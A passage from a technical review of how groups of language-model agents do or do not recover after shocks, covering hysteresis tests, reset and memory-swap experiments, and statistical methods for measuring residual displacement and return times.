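Noise must also be weak compared with the speed. Otherwise it pushes the system into the other state before it reaches the fold, which makes the loop smaller. Berglund and Gentz find that above a certain noise level, the area falls short of A₀ by an amount that depends on the noise but hardly on the speed. This matters for groups of agents because, according to *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, a finite number N of interacting units acts roughly like noise with a strength proportional to 1/√N, so the noise is about ten times as strong with fifty agents as with five thousand.

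Noise can change the exponent as well. In *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent* (2023), the exponent fell steadily to nearly 0.2 as noise increased. Sun, Li and colleagues instead found two regimes in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026). The area in excess of A₀ grows as v^(2/3) in fast sweeps and as v^(1/3) in slow ones, where random fluctuations have time to act. The sweep speed that separates the two regimes rises in proportion to temperature. They found this pattern in magnetic alloys and in several simulations, including one of a magnet that behaves much like the conformity model.

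An invented example shows how much slower the sweeps may have to be. Each loop has an area of 1 at full speed. In the last two rows, half of that area comes from two stable states and would remain however slow the sweep.

| Loop area | Full speed | One eighth | One 64th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag with exponential recovery | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Lag with fractional memory of order 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
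| Two stable states, exponent 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Two stable states, exponent 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Three speeds are enough to tell ordinary lag from two stable states here, but two similar speeds might not be. The remaining area, A₀, is harder to estimate. Using the two slower sweeps in the last row and assuming an exponent of 2/3 gives an estimate of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Even in alloy experiments, Sun and colleagues could not reach the slow limit and had to extrapolate A₀.

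De Marzo and colleagues gave each ordinary agent about 1.5 turns at each value of the parameter they swept. Repeating the sweep with 12 and then 96 turns per value would show how much of their hysteresis loop is due to slow recovery.

### Starting from both sides

A more direct test doesn't need the sweep. The experimenter starts some groups at 90% cooperation and others at 20%, gives them identical rules and payoffs, and lets them run without intervening. If both sets of groups end near the same level, the starting level had no lasting effect. If their levels remain different, the settled state may depend on the past. Because the test compares the groups with each other, the experimenter doesn't need to know the correct equilibrium in advance.

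De Marzo and colleagues started 25 runs from each of seven splits. Their results for the gender question show all four kinds of evidence for alternative stable states that Schröder and colleagues accepted in a 2005 review of ecological experiments: a sudden jump when a condition changes gradually, a failure to recover after a disturbance ends, different outcomes from different starting points, and different outcomes by chance from the same starting point.

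Such evidence is convincing only if the states are stable and the conditions are the same. Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments and considered 21 of them suitable as tests. Of those 21, 13 showed alternative stable states.

All four kinds of evidence can also mislead if the experiment is too short. A group that recovers very slowly will seem to have failed to recover, and groups slowly converging from two starting points will seem to have settled in different states.

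### Lingering near a state that has vanished

In the conformity model, slow recovery can look exactly like settling. With conformity b = 1.5, a group can keep an opinion it dislikes only if the bias h against that opinion is below 0.138. For example, a shock might make everyone support opinion B in two very large groups that favour opinion A, one with h = 0.13 and the other with h = 0.15.

| Sweeps after the shock | Support for B, h = 0.13 | Support for B, h = 0.15 |
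|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 85% | 81% |
| 20 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 83% | 65% |
| 30 | 83% | 15% |
| 40 | 83% | 4% |

The group with h = 0.13 settles at 83% support for B and stays there. The group with h = 0.15 has no equilibrium with a majority for B, but it moves very slowly past the point where a slightly weaker bias would produce one. It takes about 31 sweeps to reach 90% support for A. After 20 sweeps, both groups still have a large majority for B, so an experimenter who stopped there would probably record both as permanently flipped.

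The length of the delay follows from the equation for the average opinion, dm/dt = tanh[b(m + h)] − m. For h just above the boundary, let ε be h − 0.138 and let y be the distance from the point where m changes most slowly. Near that point,

dy/dt ≈ ε + 0.87y²

Adding up the time spent at each value of y gives a total of about π/√(0.87ε), or 3.4/√ε, sweeps. This is about 14 sweeps at h = 0.20, 31 at h = 0.15 and 83 at h = 0.14. The time doubles whenever the distance to the boundary shrinks to a quarter of its previous value, so no fixed waiting time is long enough for every group.

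The recovery also speeds up after its slowest point, whereas an exponential recovery only slows down. Fitting an exponential to the first 15 sweeps at h = 0.15 would suggest a permanent displacement, which the next 15 sweeps would disprove.

A faster test is to start new groups with support for B slightly below the suspected equilibrium, for example at 78%. Support then rises towards 83% if h = 0.13 but falls if h = 0.15. The direction of the drift shows whether the equilibrium exists, so there is no need to wait for the whole recovery. The drift is only about half a point per sweep in either case, so the test needs very large groups or an average over many smaller ones.

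### Waiting for every member to be replaced

In 1983, the ecologists Connell and Sousa argued that researchers must wait until all the individuals present at the start have been replaced before calling a community stable. A forest of old trees may last for centuries after the climate has become too dry for seedlings, so only a new generation of trees can show that the forest maintains itself. Applying this and other requirements, Connell and Sousa found no convincing case of multiple stable states in natural communities that people did not exploit.

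De Marzo's agents remember nothing, so only their opinions need replacing. When the software picks agents at random from a group of 50, it takes about 4.5 sweeps on average for every agent to have at least one turn and choose its opinion again. But the group with h = 0.15 in the example keeps a majority for B for 27 sweeps, about six times as long. One full turnover is therefore the minimum time to wait, and a state that lasts longer may still disappear.

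Agents with a sliding window that covers 20 rounds take 20 rounds to replace all their records. If a group is still at 75% cooperation after that, what its agents have done since the shock must be keeping it there.

A shared log complicates the rule because it lasts longer than the agents, so a turnover is complete only when the log's entries from the shock are gone too. If the software never deletes entries, the turnover is never complete and the rule can't be applied.

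Deleting old entries doesn't settle the matter either, because agents can rewrite old material into new entries, as Jones and Hauert's did. An accusation that lasts only because nobody deletes it would disappear once the old entries were replaced, but one that agents keep copying into new entries would survive any number of turnovers, so it passes the test that Connell and Sousa had in mind. The experimenter should therefore record when the last original entry disappeared and whether copies of it remained.

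### When the sweep becomes part of the record

By the time the reward falls back to its starting value, agents that remember have a record of its whole rise and fall. They start the next loop with that memory, so the second loop can differ from the first even if nothing else has changed. De Marzo's repeated loops all tested the same system because its agents kept no history.

The toy agent with a full history, whose behaviour equals the average of everything it has experienced, shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a condition rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 rounds, then falls steadily back to 0 over another 100. When the condition passes 0.5, the agent's behaviour is 0.25 on the way up and 0.58 on the way down, a gap of 0.33. In a second identical loop, the gap at the same point is only 0.09, because the longer history makes the agent respond less to each new round.

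Slowing the sweep does not shrink the loop. If each rise and each fall takes 1,000 rounds, the gaps are again 0.33 and 0.09, because stretching a history evenly doesn't change its average. The usual test would therefore wrongly indicate hysteresis, because this agent has only one equilibrium for each condition. If the condition is held at 0.5, the behaviour approaches 0.5 from either side. When the condition stops halfway up the first 100-round rise, the behaviour needs another 200 rounds to come within 0.05. When it stops halfway up the first 1,000-round rise, the behaviour needs another 2,000, because there is ten times as much history to outweigh.

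An agent with a 20-round memory window behaves as the test assumes. Its gap falls from about 0.2 in the 100-round sweep to 0.02 in the 1,000-round sweep, and the second loop looks like the first. A sweep is therefore informative if the condition changes little over the length of the agents' memory, but no sweep is slow enough for agents that never forget.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by using fresh copies of the agents for each branch and keeping the reward fixed during each test. One group first settles at a low reward and another at a high one, for the same number of rounds, and the experimenter saves the full state of each. This is possible because the agents are software; ecologists can't copy a lake. For every reward in between, the experimenter then moves one copy of each saved group directly to that reward and keeps it there. No copy has seen the other branch or the other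 intermediate rewards, and the copies being compared have equally long records.

If the two copies converge, the difference between them was a slow recovery. If they don't, the experimenter still has to check that the wait was long compared with the history each copy started with before calling the difference hysteresis. Copies with 50 rounds of history can be compared after 500 rounds, but copies with 5,000 rounds may need far longer.

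### How long a state must last to count

Taken literally, the requirement of an infinitely slow sweep would rule out hysteresis in any finite group that can switch sides by chance. Given enough time at each value of the condition, the group would switch between its two states many times, so its average would depend only on the present condition and the loop would vanish.

Physicists have found that the hysteresis loop shrinks as sweeps get slower in systems with two states and some randomness. In *Power-laws in the dynamic hysteresis of quantum nonlinear photonic resonators* (2015), calculations that included fluctuations showed the loop area falling in inverse proportion to the sweep time once the sweeps were slow enough. *Dynamic Hysteresis Across a Dissipative Multi-Mode Phase Transition* (2023) reports an experiment with atoms in which the area fell nearly as fast, in proportion to the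 sweep time to the power −0.87. The researchers could not use slower sweeps because the apparatus kept losing atoms.

Whether a group has hysteresis depends on the time span. For example, after a shock flips a group of 50 agents with b = 1.5 and no bias, the group settles into its new majority within about 5 sweeps and keeps it for 3,600 on average. The majority has a 95% chance of lasting at least 180 sweeps. Over any period between 10 and 180 sweeps, the group has two persistent states and can be said to have hysteresis. Over 100,000 sweeps, both states are part of one long pattern of fluctuation.

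Near the boundary, a small group may have no such period. When 50 agents all start on the disfavoured side, they take an average of about 27 sweeps to reach an even split at h = 0.13 and about 19 at h = 0.15. An infinitely large group stays flipped at h = 0.13 and returns at h = 0.15, but in groups of 50 the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The boundary becomes sharp only in much larger groups. At h = 0.13, the flipped state lasts an average of about 1,000 sweeps with 2,000 agents and roughly 140,000 with 5,000.

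A useful claim of hysteresis therefore includes the number of agents and how long the change lasted, for example that groups of 50 kept the new majority for 100 sweeps in at least 95% of runs. A majority that lasts 3,600 sweeps is effectively permanent for an operator who starts a new group every 100 sweeps, but it is a slow recovery for one who runs the same group for a million.

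## Where is the memory of a shock stored?

If twenty agents still cooperate only 75% of the time long after a disruption, the cause could be text in their contexts, notes in their memory stores, entries in the shared log, or just the agents' reactions to each other's latest moves. The cooperation curve may look the same in every case. To find the cause, an experimenter can restore these parts of the full state to what they would have been without the shock, first one at a time and then together.

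### A reset experiment

The experimenter starts two groups from the same saved state at round 50, disrupts one for ten rounds, and leaves the other undisturbed as a control. By round 200, the disrupted group has levelled off at 75%, while the control is still at 90%. The experimenter then makes many copies of the disrupted group, replaces one or more parts of each copy with the corresponding parts of the control, and lets the copies continue. The replacements come from the control at round 200 because parts saved at round 50, though also free of the shock, would lack 150 rounds of history, and the length of a record can itself change behaviour.

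The software restores current behaviour by making 90% of the agents pay in for one round and then no longer interfering, because there is no file to copy. That round goes into the contexts and the log like any other, so this reset slightly changes those records too.

| Parts restored | Cooperation afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared log | returns to 90% and stays there | entries in the log were keeping it down |
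| Shared log | rises, then falls back to 75% | another part still holds the shock, and agents copy it back into the log |
| Log or notes alone, then both | returns only when both are restored | either one is enough to keep it down |
| Current behaviour | returns to 90% and stays there | the agents were holding each other at the lower level |
| Everything | stays at 75% | the experimenter has missed a store or a setting |

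A group without records can give the result for current behaviour. De Marzo's groups would do so, because their current opinions were their only memory of the shock.

Resetting one part at a time can miss the cause when a shock has left traces in several parts. Suppose the notes and the log both contain an accusation against agent 7, and either is enough to keep cooperation at 75%. Resetting only one of them leaves cooperation at 75%, so an experimenter who tried only single resets would conclude that neither matters. Four parts allow 16 combinations of resets, but ten are enough to begin with: nothing, everything, each part alone, and everything except each part in turn.

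Restoring everything makes the copy identical to the control run, so the two must behave the same, apart from chance. A return to 90% therefore can't show where the shock was stored. If the copy doesn't return to 90%, the experimenter has overlooked something, such as a reward that never went back to its old value.

The experimenter can also copy the disrupted group's log into the control run. If cooperation in that run falls to 75%, the log alone can produce the whole effect.

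Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, use a convenient measure for swaps of this kind. Adapted to the reset experiment, the share of the shock's effect that remains after a reset is

(c_reset − c_control) / (c_shocked − c_control)

where each c is a settled level of cooperation. If restoring the log raises cooperation from 75% to 84%, the share is (84 − 90)/(75 − 90), or 40%.

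### Deletion needs its own control

Deleting a record is also a disturbance. It shortens the prompt, may remove useful information, and can leave notes that refer to deleted entries. The experimenter should therefore make the same deletion in the control run.

Suppose the experimenter empties the log, and cooperation in the disrupted group rises from 75% to 82%. How much of the shock's remaining effect was stored in the log depends on what emptying it does to the control run, where cooperation was 90%. If the control run stays at 90%, the log held only about half of the effect. If it falls to 82%, the two groups no longer differ, and the log held all of it.

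Replacing an agent's log with one from another run creates a different problem from emptying it, because the new log may contradict the agent's notes. Swapping logs between two undisturbed runs would show how much this mismatch affects the agents.

Filler text can help separate the effect of a record's content from that of its length. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 96 responses in which GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried over something from its earlier replies, such as a made-up fact. They replaced all those earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the responses again. The error disappeared in all 96 cases, which suggests that the content of the replies caused it. However, they did not report regenerating the responses with the original replies in place, and some errors might have disappeared on a second try anyway.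 The filler also affected the output in one case, where the model apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text".

### Removing one item from one agent

The closest thing to a full reset experiment was done on single agents. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an agent read an item, such as a home address or a preference, and continued the session until the item appeared in its answers, summaries and plans. They then applied different resets to copies of that agent and compared each copy with an otherwise identical agent that had never seen the item.

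In one test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew this preference. The twin, which had not read the preference, avoided that provider in 32% of cases. Agents that had read it avoided the provider in 100%. Deleting the memory record or telling them to forget made no difference, and removing the original text from the session but keeping the summaries and plans lowered the figure only to 80%. Restoring a state saved before the preference and replaying the rest of the session without it lowered the figure to 32%. None of the agents mentioned the preference, so a search of their outputs would have missed its influence.

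Deleting only the item can leave an agent acting less like its twin than deleting nothing. Yao and colleagues cut the item out of the model's cache, which holds the results of its earlier computations. The model had computed the rest of the cache with the item in view, so traces of the item remained. On a scale where 0 means acting exactly like the twin, the agents scored 0.38 with no reset and 0.47 after this cut. Removing everything derived from the item as well gave 0.23, and only replaying gave 0.

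Replaying one agent's session without an item works if the agent's later inputs would have been the same without it. In a group, those inputs would have changed. If agent 7 had never read a false report, it would have played differently, and so would the agents that reacted to it. The experimenter therefore has to rerun the whole group from the saved state, which amounts to a control run. To clean up a group without rerunning it, operators must make a deletion from shared memory reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original, which *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes as an open problem.

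Some effects also lie outside the group. *L3M* (2026) describes software that can return an agent to an earlier turn, or start a new agent from any point in its log, but cannot undo a web request already sent. This is one reason to run reset experiments in closed games before trying them on deployed agents.

### Swapping memories between agents

Moving memories from one agent to another can reveal stores that the experimenter has overlooked. In the simulated society of *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, two agents exchanged their memory stores and conversations but kept their personas. Without the exchange, a regular partner of the first agent sent it 574 messages over the next day. After the exchange, the partner sent it none and sent 30 to the agent that now had the first agent's memories. But each agent still followed the same accounts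 as before, so the partner's public posts still reached the first agent, which replied 272 times. Part of the relationship was therefore stored on the platform, outside both agents. This was only one pair, but an experimenter who restored just contexts, notes and logs would have missed the list of followed accounts.

The same paper shows why effects measured one at a time may not add up to their combined effect. Across twenty pairs of agents with very different personas, giving one agent the other's memories moved its test answers about 60% of the way towards the other's. Swapping the persona instead moved them almost as far, so the two shares add up to more than 100%. This can happen partly because the paper measured distances across many traits at once, and such distances don't simply add.

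Replacing the model does not reliably reset an agent if the new model inherits the history. Choi and colleagues had a large and a small version of the same model, Qwen3.5, take over from each other partway through series of related tasks. In a shopping task, the large model normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small one. After taking over the small model's history, it did so almost as rarely as the small model. Summarizing the history weakened such effects but did not always improve results, since it can remove good habits as well as bad ones. Across three kinds of task, the large model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the small model's full history and 29.9% with summaries. The small model completed 28.6% with the large model's full history and 14.7% with summaries.

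### Restoring an agent's self-description

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring one part of an agent's state is enough for it to recover. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its written self-description said it was careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive agent that avoids caveats. The agent then received five messages asking for fast answers with few caveats, and it could store these in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

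| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| New description with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 |

About 68% of the shift in style remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0). Tallam calls this share a hysteresis ratio. For thoroughness, it was 94%. Both figures are rough because some ratings had reached the top of the scale and could not show a larger difference.

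The agent's memories clearly affected its answers, but they contained explicit requests for quick answers, so they may not have preserved an effect of the edited description. An agent that had kept its original description throughout might have stored the same requests and answered in the same way. Tallam's experiment didn't include such an agent, so the whole 68% could come from the requests. The experiment also tested the agent only once after the restoration, so it can't show whether the shift would have faded as new messages arrived.

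Tallam's later pilot compared texts directly instead of relying on a model's ratings. It tested two small models on ten tasks, running each task three times with different random seeds. Tallam converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured its distance from the embedding of the control answer to the same task.

| Average distance from control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
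|---|---|---|
| New description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| New description with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The ratio of the distance after the restoration to the distance before it averaged 0.78 and 0.80 over all answers. Tallam acknowledges that this result could reflect either stored influence or sensitivity to any change in the context.

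The memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, which Tallam had written in advance and which had nothing to do with the edit. After the restoration, the model's input was the original description and this set, just as it would have been if Tallam had never edited the description. The remaining distance of about 0.15 therefore reflects how the 50 items affected the answers and can't measure what was left of the edit. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the answers in the set were short.

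The ratios also are not corrected for chance differences between answers. Tallam compared each control answer with itself, so its distance was zero by definition, but two answers to the same prompt normally differ. If they differed by 0.10, for example, subtracting this from the average distances for GPT-4o mini would lower the ratio from 0.76 to 0.51.

Tallam planned a larger study with a condition that restores the original description and clears the memory. This makes the model's context the same as in the control condition. Tallam recognizes that the model must therefore return to its control behaviour, apart from chance, whatever effect the memory had before. The condition is still useful because it measures how much answers differ by chance.

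The planned study also includes filler text as long as the memory, which would show whether the memory's content matters. But finding out what remains of the edit would require sending the same messages to agents with the edited description and agents with the original, letting both groups write their own memories, and then comparing the effects of those memories under the original description.

### Erasing an opponent's defections

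If records of past defections keep agents from cooperating, erasing those records might restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this with four models in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the software left the history alone, erased the opponent's defections, kept only the last 3 rounds, or kept only the last 7.

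From round 14 onwards, cooperation averaged 5.06 percentage points lower when the software erased the defections and 5.36 points lower when it did nothing. This 0.3-point difference is no evidence that the erasure either helped or hurt, because its standard error would be about 4 points even if every round were independent. The results therefore don't support Monoli and colleagues' conclusion that erasing the evidence deepens the collapse of cooperation. They argue that by then agents have settled into a pattern of retaliation that no longer depends on the evidence.

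Much of the decline in cooperation after the erasure comes from including round 0 in the earlier average. All the agents with access to the game's history cooperated in round 0, before they had seen the opponent play, but their cooperation fell to 4% or less after a single defection. Including round 0 raises their average before the erasure from about 10.4% to 16.8%. Across the four conditions, their cooperation fell by an average of 7.6 points after the erasure, or about 1.2 points if round 0 is left out.

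In half the runs, the agents saw no history, so there was nothing to erase. Their cooperation still fell by 5.95 points in the condition that was supposed to erase defections, and by 0.69 points in the control. Chance alone can evidently produce changes as large as those the paper attributes to erasure.

The experiment also can't show whether agents recover, because the shock never ended. Defecting against a program that always defects earns 1 point per round, while cooperating earns nothing, so an agent that understood the situation would have kept defecting after the erasure. Even if an agent had gone back to its initial trust, the program would have defected again in the next round, and the agent would have had to react to that.

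Monoli and colleagues also suggest that the agents' own written reflections kept them defecting. In half of the runs, the agents wrote reflections that the software put into later prompts and did not erase. This explanation is plausible because Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found in *Computation, Not Memory* that an agent follows reasoning written for a slightly different history even when its own history contradicts it.

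The results only weakly support this explanation. Across all four conditions, cooperation fell by 8.26 points with reflections and by 2.65 points without them. But the gap was similar in the control, where cooperation fell by 7.84 points with reflections and by 2.88 points without them. Reflections may have reduced cooperation over time, whether or not anything was erased. A better test would use an opponent that defects for several rounds and then cooperates. When the opponent switches, the software would erase the game records, the reflections, both or neither.

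### When the shock removes memories

A group can also fail to return because it has lost useful records. A burst of false reports might fill the twenty agents' memory stores and push out the records of fifty cooperative rounds. Such records can matter, since invented histories of cooperation greatly increased cooperation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Deleting the false reports wouldn't restore the old records, but loading the memory stores from the control run would, so the reset experiment should include both. If only loading the control run's stores works, the group has probably lost useful records, although the deletion may also have missed notes derived from the false reports.

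Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, studied a shock of this kind in single agents. They reduced the storage space for an agent's memory in steps from 100% to 25% of its original size, then restored it in steps. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B and performed seven kinds of task, including long conversations and simulated household chores. Wu and Huang used two measures of the damage. The residual deficit, D, is the score before the cut minus the score after the space has been fully restored. The loop area, H, compares scores at the same amount of space on the way down and on the way up:

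H = |∮ C db| / (C₁ Δb)

Here C is the agent's score, C₁ is its initial value, b is the fraction of the original space available, and Δb is the range of b, which was 0.75. If the score follows the same path both ways, H is zero.

| Way of saving space | Share of initial score kept at 25% of the space | Residual deficit (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete what the agent has not used recently | 59% | 17.5 |
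| Summarize | 70% | 12.4 |
| Compress in several steps, never rebuild | 76% | 10.1 |
| Keep only the most valuable entries | 79% | 6.6 |
| CrystalMem | 84% | 1.1 |

Once the space was restored, the first four methods regained only 71% to 89% of their initial scores, with loop areas between 0.086 and 0.207. CrystalMem, Wu and Huang's own method, regained 98.4%, with a loop area of 0.010. It compresses entries in steps but keeps their key facts. When space returns, the model rewrites the full entries, and the software accepts a new version only if it agrees with those facts. The compressed notes alone were not enough to fully restore the score. With rebuilding switched off, the deficit rose to 6.5 points, about the same as for keeping only the most valuable entries.

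Wu and Huang also derive a minimum loss for any method that either keeps an entry whole or deletes it. Let u be the number of points an entry contributes to the score, and p the largest probability that the agent comes across the same information again during the recovery. The expected loss is at least the sum of u(1 − p) over all deleted entries. If an agent deletes ten entries worth 2 points each, and each has a 30% chance of turning up again, its expected loss is at least 14 points compared with an agent that kept everything.

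Wu and Huang call this effect "memory hysteresis", but it could also be slow recovery. The probability p grows with time if the information keeps turning up, so the agent may eventually relearn what it lost. The loss is permanent only if the information never comes back. Wu and Huang tested a single schedule, in which the space returned in three steps, and did not extend the period at full space. Agents with unlimited memory that received the same tasks ended with an average score of 58.8, compared with 57.4 for CrystalMem and 40.0 to 52.8 for the other methods. Harder later tasks therefore can't explain the other methods' low scores. Running all the agents for longer at full space would show whether the gap closes.

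## How should recovery be measured when the old state may not come back?

If a group may never return to its old state, the experimenter has to measure both how long any return takes and how much of the shock's effect remains over time. Measuring the remaining effect requires a reference to compare the group with.

### The same group without the shock

Agents change even when nothing disturbs them, so a group's behaviour just before a shock may be a poor reference for measuring recovery. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* followed 15 undisturbed conversations among three agents for 1,000 rounds each. The meaning of their texts moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off, at an average distance of 0.192 (0 would mean no change). If such a group were shocked in round 20, its texts might never return to what they were in that round, even if the shock had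 no effect.

A control run is a better reference than the old state because it drifts in the same way as the shocked run. Both runs start from the same saved state, and the displacement d(t) is the difference between them at time t.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test a remedy for outdated information. A Qwen3-14B agent did simulated household tasks, and at one point the software showed it what it would have seen two actions earlier. Two copies of the agent then started from the same later state, and one carried on while the other looked around again. Looking again can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so only pairs can show whether a gain of 3 points came from 3 rescues per hundred runs and no harm, or from 20 rescues and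 17 harms.

Comparing paired runs also reveals damage that appears late. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared clean and disturbed runs of agents that solved scientific problems over several turns. For two kinds of disturbance, 74% and 58% of the failures appeared only after two or more further turns, when the agent used the affected information again. For three other kinds, between 82% and 94% appeared immediately. An experimenter who stops at the first normal-looking round could therefore record a recovery before the damage appears. As with committed transitions, a return should count only if the group stays within the tolerance for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

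### Many runs instead of one

Xiao and colleagues removed the randomness from their agent's output, so any difference within a pair came from the extra look. Most agents' outputs are partly random, however, so two copies of a group drift apart even without a shock. The experimenter therefore needs to compare many shocked runs with many control runs, round by round.

The difference between the two averages is the simplest choice for d(t), but opposite deviations can cancel out, as Magistrali and Shani's runs showed. Comparing whole distributions avoids this. Khalighi and colleagues did so by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose all the control groups stay at 70% cooperation, while half of the shocked groups settle at 50% and the other half at 90%. Both averages are 70%, but the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.5.

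That gap is never exactly zero in practice. With 20 runs in each set, it averages about 0.25 even if the shock has had no effect. The experimenter can measure this noise floor, which would otherwise look like lasting damage, by comparing two sets of control runs.

### Fitting a residual and a rate

Once d(t) is available, a curve with a residual can describe complete and incomplete recovery alike:

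d(t) = r + (d₀ − r) g(t)

Here d₀ is the displacement when the shock ends, r is the residual displacement, and g is a function that starts at 1 and falls to 0. For exponential recovery, g(t) = e^(−kt). For a power law, g(t) can be (1 + t/τ)^(−p), where τ sets the time scale and p sets how steeply the tail falls. If r is zero, the group returns completely to its old state.

A residual changes the return time even when it is smaller than the tolerance. With exponential recovery, the time to come within a distance c of the control runs is

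T = (1/k) ln[(d₀ − r)/(c − r)]

as long as r is less than c. For a shock of 50 points, a recovery rate of 0.2 per round and a tolerance of 5 points, T is 11.5 rounds with no residual and 19.1 with a residual of 4 points. With a residual of 5 points, the group never gets inside the tolerance. All three groups have the same recovery rate, so r and k are more informative than T.

The fit's weak point is that a slow tail and a residual can look alike. The table compares a power-law recovery (τ = 5, p = 1) that is eventually complete with an exponential recovery (k = 0.18) that leaves a permanent residual of 8 points.

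| Rounds after the shock | Power law, no residual | Exponential, residual of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 8.0 |

Over the first 30 rounds the curves are never more than 2 points apart, a gap that noise in a small experiment would easily hide. An experimenter who stopped there should fit both shapes and report both residuals, about 0 under one and 8 under the other. They should also report the number of rounds observed, because continuing the same experiment to round 200 would show which shape is right.

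Early data can still give a rough forecast of the later level. In the undisturbed conversations of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, an exponential curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted that level with an average error of 0.060, nearly a third of the level itself. Using such a forecast in place of a longer run would therefore be risky.

Rounds within a run resemble each other, so 20 runs of 100 rounds give far fewer than 2,000 independent measurements, and the error bars on such a fit should come from resampling whole runs. The fit also makes no sense when the curve speeds up late, as it does for a conformist group that lingers near an equilibrium that no longer exists, or when some runs return to the old state and others flip to a new one. In those cases the runs should be shown separately.

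### Runs that have not returned by the end

Suppose an experimenter watches ten shocked groups for 60 rounds. Six return to their old state, after 10, 15, 20, 25, 35 and 45 rounds, and four do not. The average for the six is 25 rounds, but it leaves out the slowest groups. Entering 60 for the other four raises the average to 39, which is still too low because their return times, if they have any, are longer than 60. The data don't justify recording them as permanent failures either, since they might still return after round 60. Statisticians call these four observations censored, meaning that the experimenter knows only that any return takes more than 60 rounds.

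The data show directly that half the groups had returned by round 35 and 60% by round 60. An average return time also depends on what happens after round 60, which has to be assumed. If every group has the same constant chance of returning in each round, the best estimate of the average is the total time under observation divided by the number of returns, (150 + 240)/6, or 65 rounds. If the other four groups have flipped for good, there is no finite average.

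When runs stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method uses each one for as long as it lasted. Each time a group returns, the method multiplies the share of groups still displaced by the fraction of groups under observation that did not return at that moment. Suppose one of the four slow groups had crashed at round 30, when 60% of groups were still displaced. Five groups would then remain under observation, so the return at round 35 would lower the share to 0.6 × 4/5, or 48%.

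The method assumes that a run's reason for stopping is unrelated to recovery, which is usually true of a software crash. A run that ends because the agents have gone bankrupt violates this assumption and should be counted as a separate outcome.

### Does drift level off by itself?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that language models in long conversations settle at a bounded distance from their goal instead of drifting ever further. In their main controlled test, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted more and more with these rules, such as adding personal anecdotes. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with GPT-4.1's. They measured the difference, D, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of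 probabilities are identical.

They then asked whether D tends to fall when it is high, using the regression

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

When the slope b is negative, D tends to fall after high values and rise after low ones. Its average change is zero at −a/b. In some conversations, the researchers also repeated the original goal at turns 3 and 6.

| Model | Slope b | Estimated level | Slope b with reminders | Level with reminders |
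|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

All six slopes are negative, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force, but pure noise would also give a negative slope. If D is drawn independently at each turn from the same distribution with mean μ, the expected change is μ − D(t), so the slope is −1. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of that value. Independent noise would also make the regression explain half of the variation in the changes, and it explained 49% for both GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders.

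Independent noise around a fixed average is bounded, so these results are compatible with the paper's main conclusion. However, they give no return time, because under independent noise a high value at one turn doesn't affect the next. The slope of −2.44 can't be taken literally either, because it would mean that a value one unit above the level is followed by one 1.44 units below it, then one 2.07 units above, and so on without limit. The slope is more likely the result of too little data. An eight-turn conversation provides seven pairs of turns, and the rank correlations reported with the regressions are all values that seven pairs can produce.

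With reminders, the estimated level in this test fell for two models but rose for Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate test, where models played customers shopping or booking flights, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% for all three models. Another model's ratings of how well they kept to their goals also rose, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. These results show that a reminder can shift the level. They don't show whether the models would have returned on their own, because the pressure in the first test grew at every turn and neither test had a shock that ended.

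### Short records make recovery look faster

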